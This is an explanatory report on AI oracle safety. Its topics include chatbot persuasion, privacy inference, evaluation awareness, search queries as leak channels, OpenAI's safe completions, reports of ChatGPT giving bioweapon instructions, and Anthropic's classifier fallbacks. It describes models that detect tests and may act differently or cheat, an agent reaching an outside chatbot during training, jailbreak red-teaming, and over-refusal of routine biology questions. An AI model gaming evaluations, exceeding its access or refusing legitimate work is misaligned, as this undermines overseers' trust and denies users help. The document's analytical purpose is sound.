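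On politics, too, the human persuaders were strangers, and a listener's doctor or sister might have been more persuasive than a champion debater. The alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. A 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, is titled *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. If that holds generally, a chatbot is a reasonable way to learn about an election. False claims would still be a concern, because people in the 2026 experiments could barely detect them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied.

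### What might reduce the influence

Illinois has limited therapy by chatbot in law, while OpenAI responded to the April update by changing its own training and testing. It restored the old model and promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and block a release over bad behaviour even when users liked the new version. It also promised a choice of personalities, which could make matters worse because users may pick a flattering one. The rollback removed the worst behaviour, but OpenAI did not include a measurement of sycophancy before and after in either of its accounts. Cheng's tests came partly after these promises and included GPT-5, but an average over 11 models cannot show whether OpenAI's changes worked.

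Changing the training is harder than removing one bad signal. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts what people will like, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the answers with more potential to disempower the user.

In Cheng's experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but the reply still affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. The effect was no smaller when the reply was written in a machine-like style instead of a warm one.

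Reminders to take a break might interrupt a session that has gone on for hours, and so help someone who is coming to depend on the system, but they do not change the answers. The effects on single questions appeared after eight rounds of chat or about ten minutes of argument, probably before most reminders would arrive. None of the experiments described here tested such reminders, so they do not show whether reminders reduce long-term dependence.

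Limiting the form of the answer reduced the AI's influence most clearly, much as the designers of low-bandwidth oracles proposed. In one of the 2026 experiments, the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'. However, people rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, by almost 12 points out of 100 in each case.

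## What an oracle learns from questions and from its own searches

Shorter answers weaken an oracle's influence on the people who ask, but the oracle still learns from their questions. The Oxford researchers considered limiting this by telling the oracle as little as possible, but they expected that to help less than resetting the oracle or running it inside simulations. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a superintelligence could deduce a huge amount from any question.

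The argument again uses Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can calculate exactly how much a message reveals to an ideal reasoner, but a superintelligence would come closer to that ideal than its operators. The operators could therefore reveal far more than they realised and never find out. An engineer who asks which of 32 alloys will last longest in a turbine reveals that people build turbines and which metals they can make, and the gaps in her list may reveal which metals they have yet to discover. The companion report allows exceptions for "certain closed situations" and for operators who compare the answers of several oracles.

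Experiments show that today's language models, though much weaker than a superintelligence, can work out a good deal about who is asking, and often whether the question is a test. These results can't settle a claim about superintelligence.

### Guessing who is asking

People have a reason to tell a chatbot more than they would tell a search engine. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives the example of someone worried about a cholesterol reading. A search engine returns general pages about cholesterol, while a chatbot can offer a first diagnosis, perhaps after reading all of the person's blood test results.

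A system can learn much about people that they never state. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, studied how well language models guess personal attributes, such as age, place and income, from ordinary text. They concluded that models could do this on a scale not previously possible, and that two common protections, anonymising the text and training the model to behave well, did not prevent it. They also explored a chatbot that draws out personal information by asking harmless-looking questions.

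In a later study of real conversations, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. About a third of the messages contained personal information. The researchers removed the messages in which people described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the information about country and gender was in the first 5% of a history.

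The country score probably exaggerates what style alone reveals. Brazilians presumably wrote many of their messages in Portuguese, and the filter screened for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, not location. Zaman and Garimella also give two different accounts of how they handled place names, so some may have stayed in the text. The gender score does not have this problem, but the result was lopsided, as the model mistook half of the women for men.

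Its written explanations suggest why. The model tended to treat technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and modern interests as young. It misread about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as Americans or Britons, and did not correctly place anyone aged 45 or over. An oracle relying on such guesses could give a software engineer in Lahore advice about American employment law. The Oxford researchers worried that a machine would infer too much, but wrong inferences are also a risk for people who don't fit its stereotypes.

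Chat histories reveal some traits better than search histories do. Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. Religion and income were easier to infer from searches, while age, education and voting preference were easier to infer from conversations.

### Do the guesses change the answers?

There is good evidence that a question's wording changes the answer. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that the model usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and that the question's stance seemed to influence the answer. They warn that this could strengthen users' existing beliefs.

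Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave AI personal assistants the stored memories of ten fictional users and asked them to handle routine messages, such as a hotel booking. In some runs they added three records of activities that pointed to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes or pregnancy, without stating it. A separate model then read only the incoming request and the assistant's reply, and tried to guess the fact.

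The added records changed what the assistants wrote. A reply for a user with diabetes might ask the hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, though nobody had requested either. The assistant had evidently used the records to work out what the user might need. When GPT-6.1-Sol had the three records, the sensitive fact appeared among the reader's three guesses 40.8 percentage points more often than when it didn't have them.

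Users often want this adjustment. The assistants had records to work from, so it is also different from changing an answer because of someone's prose style. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a chatbot gives a woman different legal or medical advice because it has guessed her gender, or gives a man's advice to the many women it mistakes for men.

### Recognising a test

Language models can also infer something about their situation when they answer. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell from a prompt that it is being tested. An early sign came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus commented during a test that someone might have inserted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

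According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, in 2025, of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI system used tools to carry out tasks.

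Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, using the question wording that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's other models. The two studies used different transcripts, so the difference between their scores is a poor measure of progress over time.

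Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can detect a test, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. Some models do raise the question in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs meant to provoke scheming. They also cite Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. In OpenAI's o3, similar reasoning emerged from training that aimed only to improve the model's abilities, so developers can produce evaluation awareness without intending to.

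If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Models that answer without writing out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six freely available models, a simple classifier using only the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

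Some of the clues that a model is being tested are easy to remove. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists stiff formatting, such as multiple-choice questions, and well-known test problems that a model has memorised. The content of a test is harder to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI models. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details.

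Models also mistake real use for testing. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, about half of the models' answers indicated a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models instructed that they were serving real users still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

### Why test questions then prove less

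Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it expects its actions in a simulation to have no consequences. It may also use the knowledge to cheat, as in the work Li and colleagues cite on Claude Opus 4.6's results in BrowseComp, a test of web searching.

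A check can be misleading if the system can tell test questions from real ones. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 1% of the questions it classifies as real and to none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80% of each kind correctly, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 implies, 0.8% of its answers to real users are harmful but only 0.2% of its answers to testers are. A set of 1,000 test questions then has a 14% chance of producing no harmful answers. That chance would be about 0.03% if the system could not tell the two kinds apart and gave harmful answers to 0.8% of both, and about 90% if it classified 99% of each kind correctly.

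The calculation assumes that the system consistently hides its behaviour, but the measurements of evaluation awareness don't show that current models do this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 freely available models, distinguishes detecting a test from behaving differently because of it. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

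Models often suspect that they are being tested, which could make them behave well in real use too, but only if they behave better when they expect a test. A model that mistakes a real hospital's database for a simulation might delete records that it would otherwise have left alone.

The random checks proposed at Oxford largely avoid the problem because every question they check is a real one. In 2025, OpenAI researchers suggested a similar method for chatbots, in which they remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write another. This doesn't remove every clue. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced as many as nine messages, how test-like a conversation seemed still depended on which model had written the earlier replies. The method also requires the company to keep and reuse users' conversations, which somewhat reduces their privacy.

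### A search is also a message

An oracle that looks things up reveals information as well as receiving it. WebGPT is a useful example because its actions were so limited. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, click on links, scroll, and find and quote text on a page, but it could not fill in forms. After browsing, it wrote an answer with references. Evaluators preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task.

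WebGPT had live access to the web in training as well as in use. Nakano and colleagues noted that if the model had been able to submit forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, training by reward would probably have reinforced it once the model stumbled on it. They thought the actual risk was very low, because the model could only send queries and follow existing links, and was far too weak to get around those limits. They said developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models web access, even in training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot during training.

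An oracle that searches the web sends information out with every query and page request, even though people often call this access "read-only" because the system can't change the pages it visits. The system chooses the words of each query, and whoever runs the search engine can read them. A ten-word query from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can carry up to about 133 bits, compared with 5 bits for a low-bandwidth oracle's choice among 32 alloys. Limits on the final answer don't apply to these queries and requests. If a counterfactual oracle could search the web, the random device could still erase its answer, but only after the search company had received its queries.

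Queries that look harmless individually can reveal a secret when someone reads them together. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks that combine a company's private documents with public web pages. In its example, an agent searches the web for how much a grocer's online traffic grew in 2020, then finds the figure, 15%, in a private document. Its next query asks about something else that stood at 15%. An observer who sees only the queries can conclude that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%.

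Rewarding an agent only for completing its research made such leaks more common, presumably because specific queries find better pages. Instructions to protect privacy had inconsistent effects. Gurung and colleagues had more success when they also penalised queries that revealed private information during training. The share of tasks in which a small model leaked fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. They designed the tasks to tempt agents into leaking and let the observer see every query, so ordinary leak rates may well be lower. Still, the result suggests that a system can reveal less in its searches without becoming less useful.

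Encrypting an agent's queries doesn't hide which websites it visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on the user's own computer. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 websites in a short burst to answer one question. An internet provider that sees only which sites the agent contacts, and when, could reconstruct over 73% of the content of the original question, by the researchers' own measure. From several sessions, it could infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits. For instance, visits to the websites of clinics and support forums could reveal a question about reproductive health.

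The attack assumes that the user has no virtual private network or similar protection. It applies less directly to a service like ChatGPT, which searches from the company's servers rather than the user's home. Asking decoy questions and visiting fewer sites made the attack 29% less effective on average, with little effect on the agents' reports. Jeong and colleagues found that many of the visits added nothing to those reports.

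A system's actions on a page can be just as revealing. *SPILLage* (2026) describes web agents that disclose things about their users through clicks, filters and scrolling, for example by choosing a filter that matches the user's marital status when the task doesn't require it. A program that checks only the agent's text would miss these disclosures.

Operators could avoid outgoing messages altogether by letting the oracle search a copy of the web stored on their own machines. This is close to the fixed data set that Karnofsky had in mind. It would be adequate for questions about medieval history, but not for questions that need current information, such as whether a train is running this morning.

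### What memory adds, and what a reset costs

A system that remembers earlier conversations can combine clues from several of them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that leaks of personal attributes can build up over repeated interactions. Memory can also make answers worse. Huang and colleagues cite two benchmarks, PersistBench and OP-Bench, in which assistants with memory often brought irrelevant old facts into their replies and became more sycophantic.

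Telling an assistant to be discreet reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-6.1-Sol to protect the user's privacy, it stopped naming sensitive facts. After subtracting the guesses it would have made without the sensitive records, the separate model could still guess the fact in 25.2% of cases, down from 40.8%. These rates are high partly because the separate model had three guesses and the researchers counted a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. With one guess, the figure was 21.0%. The instruction had almost no effect on how well the assistant did its job.

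Erasing memory after each conversation gives stronger protection, but the same experiment suggests it would make the assistants less useful. They had to respect constraints stored in memory, such as a vegetarian diet or a prior appointment, and between 90% and 98% of their replies met all the necessary ones. Without memory, they would have known none of these constraints unless the user repeated them. Someone who forgets to mention a peanut allergy before ordering dinner could get a meal that makes them seriously ill. Repeating the facts also discloses them again, so a reset mainly protects information unrelated to the current request.

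Resetting an oracle's memory before each conversation might make tests more informative. If the oracle remembers its regular users, an empty history could become another clue that a question comes from a tester. Resets remove this clue because every conversation then starts with an empty history.

A reset changes only what the system can use in its next answer, and the provider may still keep the conversation. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* notes that some providers reserve the right to use prompts to improve their models. It gives a hypothetical example of a user who describes a confidential idea for a patent, which the chatbot later suggests to someone else who asks for ideas. If the provider has already trained a new model on the conversation, erasing the chatbot's memory will not remove the idea from that model.

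## ChatGPT and biology: limiting the answer instead of refusing the question

A chatbot cannot determine what a user will do with an answer. This is a particular problem in biology, where many questions are dual-use, meaning that the answer is useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. A vaccine developer needs to know how a virus multiplies, spreads and evades the immune system, and someone who wanted to start an epidemic would need to know much the same things.

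Dual-use questions also arise outside biology. A description of a software flaw helps both the engineer who repairs it and the thief who exploits it. The engineer can often release a repair within days, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Refusing whole topics in biology also hinders very valuable research. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), he said that newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, and that they might also create new toxins.

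### From a list of topics to safe completions

OpenAI at first gave ChatGPT a list of topics to refuse. The company was not especially worried about biology then, because its models were not very good at it, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. By July 2025 it was worried enough to give ChatGPT agent, a new tool for automating everyday tasks, a precautionary "High" rating for biology, which meant applying stricter safeguards without proof that the tool was dangerous. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported that the company's safety researchers thought the tool could help novices create biological threats.

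The next month OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to handle dangerous questions differently. Earlier models had learned to either answer a question fully or refuse it, depending on whether it seemed malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that this made them too sensitive to wording. In its example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

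GPT-5 instead gives safe completions, which are answers that help as far as the safety rules allow. It answers harmless questions directly. When the rules restrict a subject without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out anything a person could follow as instructions. When it cannot safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

### How the training reward works

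OpenAI trains GPT-5 in the same two stages as GPT-4o, first on examples of good answers and then with rewards. To produce the examples, it shows a model a question and the written safety policy, then records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model discards unsafe answers. GPT-5 then trains on the remaining examples without seeing the policy, so it must learn to apply the rules from memory.

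In the second stage, two automated graders score each answer that GPT-5 writes. One gives a safety score, $s$, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The other gives a helpfulness score, $h$, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is the product of the two scores:

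$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks, "How do manufacturers grow flu virus for a vaccine?" A full answer would give the materials, quantities, equipment settings and remedies for a failed batch. A trainee at a vaccine factory needs these details, but they might also help someone trying to grow a more dangerous virus. A refusal would keep the details from that person, but it would also leave a school student without an answer. A general explanation would tell the student that manufacturers usually grow the virus in hens' eggs or tanks of cells, then inactivate or weaken it, purify it and test the result. The trainee would have to look up the details in the factory's manual.

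With invented scores, the three policies might compare like this:

| Policy | Helpfulness ($h$) | Safety ($s$) | Reward ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The general explanation gets the highest reward without the graders having to decide whether the user is a student or a terrorist. But this result depends heavily on the safety score. If the grader considered the full answer only a mild violation and gave it a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.80 and training would favour it over the general explanation. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying the scores does not guarantee this, because enough extra helpfulness can make up for a small loss of safety.

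OpenAI also had to change the policy that the safety grader applies. Under the old rule on crime, the grader checked whether a question sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now checks whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving a procedure or solving a practical problem. A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. Stated intent still matters. The model should refuse a user who writes that they want to blow up a building, even if it would otherwise answer the question.

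The reward applies to one reply at a time, so several answers that are each acceptable might together come close to a procedure, as they might with a low-bandwidth oracle.

### What OpenAI found

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use. They compared GPT-5 with o3, and also two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison is the fairer test because GPT-5 was more capable than o3 in other ways.

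GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use questions and 10 on malicious ones. The smaller model trained on safe completions also did better than its counterpart on dual-use questions and about equally well on the rest. On 620 biology prompts, some of them harmless questions that sounded dangerous, the two smaller models were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

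GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology were usually less harmful than o3's. An automated grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Because the graders were AI models applying OpenAI's own policy, the company also hired people who hadn't seen the policy to compare GPT-5's answers with o3's on 2,000 prompts about illegal or dangerous activity. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and the rest as unsafe or borderline unsafe. They also found GPT-5's answers more helpful more often. These reviewers had a good record on office tasks, but that does not qualify them to judge whether a biological procedure would work.

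Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the way OpenAI measured it. A flat refusal scored 1, the lowest score, and a reply that offered safety education without helping with the task scored 2. The smaller model trained on safe completions gained more than a full point on malicious questions, and much of this could have come from more polite refusals. Such refusals may still be worthwhile. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between answering and refusing where it is and aims only to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

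### The Wall Street Journal investigation

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation into what people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) notes that the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. They said that hundreds of users around the world had asked such questions. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Others were about spreading pathogens through the air or making measles resistant to the vaccine.

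Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, but that some users received step-by-step instructions. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed them.

Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) describes a user who asked for a recipe for the poison ricin, received detailed instructions, and only then expressed a wish to kill their parents. A system that waits for signs of bad intent would have acted too late. Limiting the answer should work better here, since a ricin recipe is dangerous whoever asks for it, but the limit still has to be enforced. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that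 employees kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5, despite its new training. It adds that, according to the *Journal*, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) points out that persistent users can also wear down the safeguards of major chatbots.

OpenAI banned the accounts of the users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons, but did not report them to the police. It is unclear how many of them meant any harm, since some people ask chatbots alarming questions only to test them. A few hundred users is a tiny number for a service with more than a billion weekly users, though it includes only those whom somebody noticed. People also sent similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI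 and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. The company also has a commercial reason to avoid annoying its customers, but the executives' concern was real. Earlier in 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, tried to use Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. Digi.no reports that Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen", because of a safeguard meant to prevent epidemics.

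### Does the AI help more than the internet?

An accurate answer does not necessarily add a new danger, since the user might have found it in a library. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to alarming transcripts that biosecurity experts gave to the *New York Times* by saying that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The important measure is uplift, or how much better a person does a task with the AI than with other sources such as the internet.

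David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, was less reassured that the facts were already public. The chatbot gave him steps he had not requested, and he told the *Times* that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A search engine seldom does this for a beginner who doesn't know what to look for. Relman's alarm shows that the answers were good, but because he is an expert, it doesn't show that a beginner could have used them.

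Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

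Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference is far too small to show that AI hindered anyone, since one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

The trial also doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily miss a real effect. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them kept human cells growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible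 range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which genetic sequences and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

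AI helped far more when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

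AI did not help participants on one task in Zhang's study. For that task, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that contained the key method, and people without AI scored slightly higher than people with it (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some of the models refused to answer.

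The two studies are compatible. AI can supply knowledge that a beginner lacks, but the beginner still has to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. Real attackers would face obstacles that the laboratory trial removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But they might have more than eight weeks and could work as a group. Neither study shows whether chatbots encourage more people to try, which could matter as much as how well each person does.

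Both studies used models from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of how much a newer model would help. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases since the previous December in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has access to the conversations. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that month, which gathered informed opinion and did not measure uplift, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two or three years.

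### Do safe completions reduce uplift?

The studies of novices do not settle this. Hong's participants used models with the separate safety classifiers turned off, so the results show roughly what the models could do rather than what a member of the public would get from them. Zhang's participants mostly used models that predated GPT-5. In OpenAI's tests, graders rated the answers, but nobody tried to carry out a procedure using them. A direct test would give one group of novices full answers and another safe completions, then compare both with a group using only the internet. It would also show how much safe completions hinder honest beginners, who presumably need the practical details most.

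Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards barely reduced misuse. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts people who did not mention a problem, and many of the tasks were test questions that a model might reasonably answer.

They also suggest giving a plausible but wrong answer instead of refusing. In their view, this often works better because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere, while a false answer wastes the user's time. This would be a bad rule for a public oracle. The system cannot distinguish an attacker from a vaccine researcher, so it would mislead both, and the researcher might act on the error. Once people knew about the rule, they would also have reason to doubt ChatGPT's correct answers about biology.

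### Different limits for different people

A general explanation is enough for most users, but a virologist may need the details it leaves out. OpenAI offers such people trusted access, which means looser limits for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises this access to institutions that have the expertise, oversight and safeguards to use advanced biological AI responsibly. The operator then no longer has to infer a person's purpose from the wording of a question. Anthropic favours a similar approach, and sends some restricted questions to a weaker model. It argues that checking users' legitimacy requires information about their accounts and institutions, and some record of what they ask.

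Institutional checks favour people who belong to a recognised laboratory. A student, or a doctor at a small clinic in a poor country, may have an equally good reason to ask but belong to no institution that OpenAI would accept. Credentials also don't reliably show what someone intends. In two of Anthropic's five cases, the users were researchers seeking help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses, work that scientists also do to understand pandemics. Anthropic linked significant dual-use research efforts to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". A laboratory run by a hostile government could meet a trusted-access programme's standards for expertise and equipment.

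## Claude Fable 5: sending restricted questions to a weaker model

OpenAI's safe completions rely on the model to leave the dangerous part out of an answer. Anthropic added a check outside the model when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI model, looks for questions in a few restricted fields. When it flags one, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

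On the same day, Anthropic released the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations it had vetted. The two products differ only in who may ask which questions, so comparing them shows fairly directly what users lose because of the restriction.

### One question's path through the system

In early July, Fable 5 in the Claude app was reportedly refusing to answer basic questions, such as how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly (NDTV Profit, 2026).

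The classifier looks for requests to do restricted work and for harmful output from Fable 5. It was trained on examples drawn from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is restricted and what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), changing the boundary between the two means rewriting the rules, preparing new examples from them, then retraining and testing the classifier. This took the company several weeks.

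*Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic published in early 2025, described the method. Language models wrote the training examples by following the rules. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions. None found one that extracted as much detail as an unguarded model would give. That early version refused far too many harmless questions. An improved one raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. For a long time Anthropic used such classifiers only on a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it extended them to most of biology.

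If the classifier flags the caterpillar question, another model answers it. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model. By August, flagged biology questions went to the newer Opus 5. The app tells the user which model answered. In July it displayed a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now and may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work". Opus 4.8 can presumably explain metamorphosis, and NDTV Profit describes a user who asked about mitochondria and received a basic answer along with the notice. Some of the "refusals" people complained about were probably answers from the weaker model.

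Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that in products other developers build on Fable 5, restricted requests do not fall back to a weaker model by default. The system blocks the request and returns a reason, and the developer has to arrange for another model to answer. A person using such a product may therefore get an error message where a user of Anthropic's own app would get an explanation.

### The four restricted categories

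The first category is cybersecurity, where Anthropic's classifiers cover writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and the other stages of an attack, such as finding targets and moving through a network. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks when the classifiers blocked it and no weaker model took over, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

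Anthropic said it went beyond its old list of weapons questions in biology and chemistry because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models outperformed specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not specifically trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

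The third category is distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions, saves the replies and trains another model to imitate them. The copy can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this happens on an industrial scale. A fallback suits this problem well because copiers who trigger it collect the weaker model's answers.

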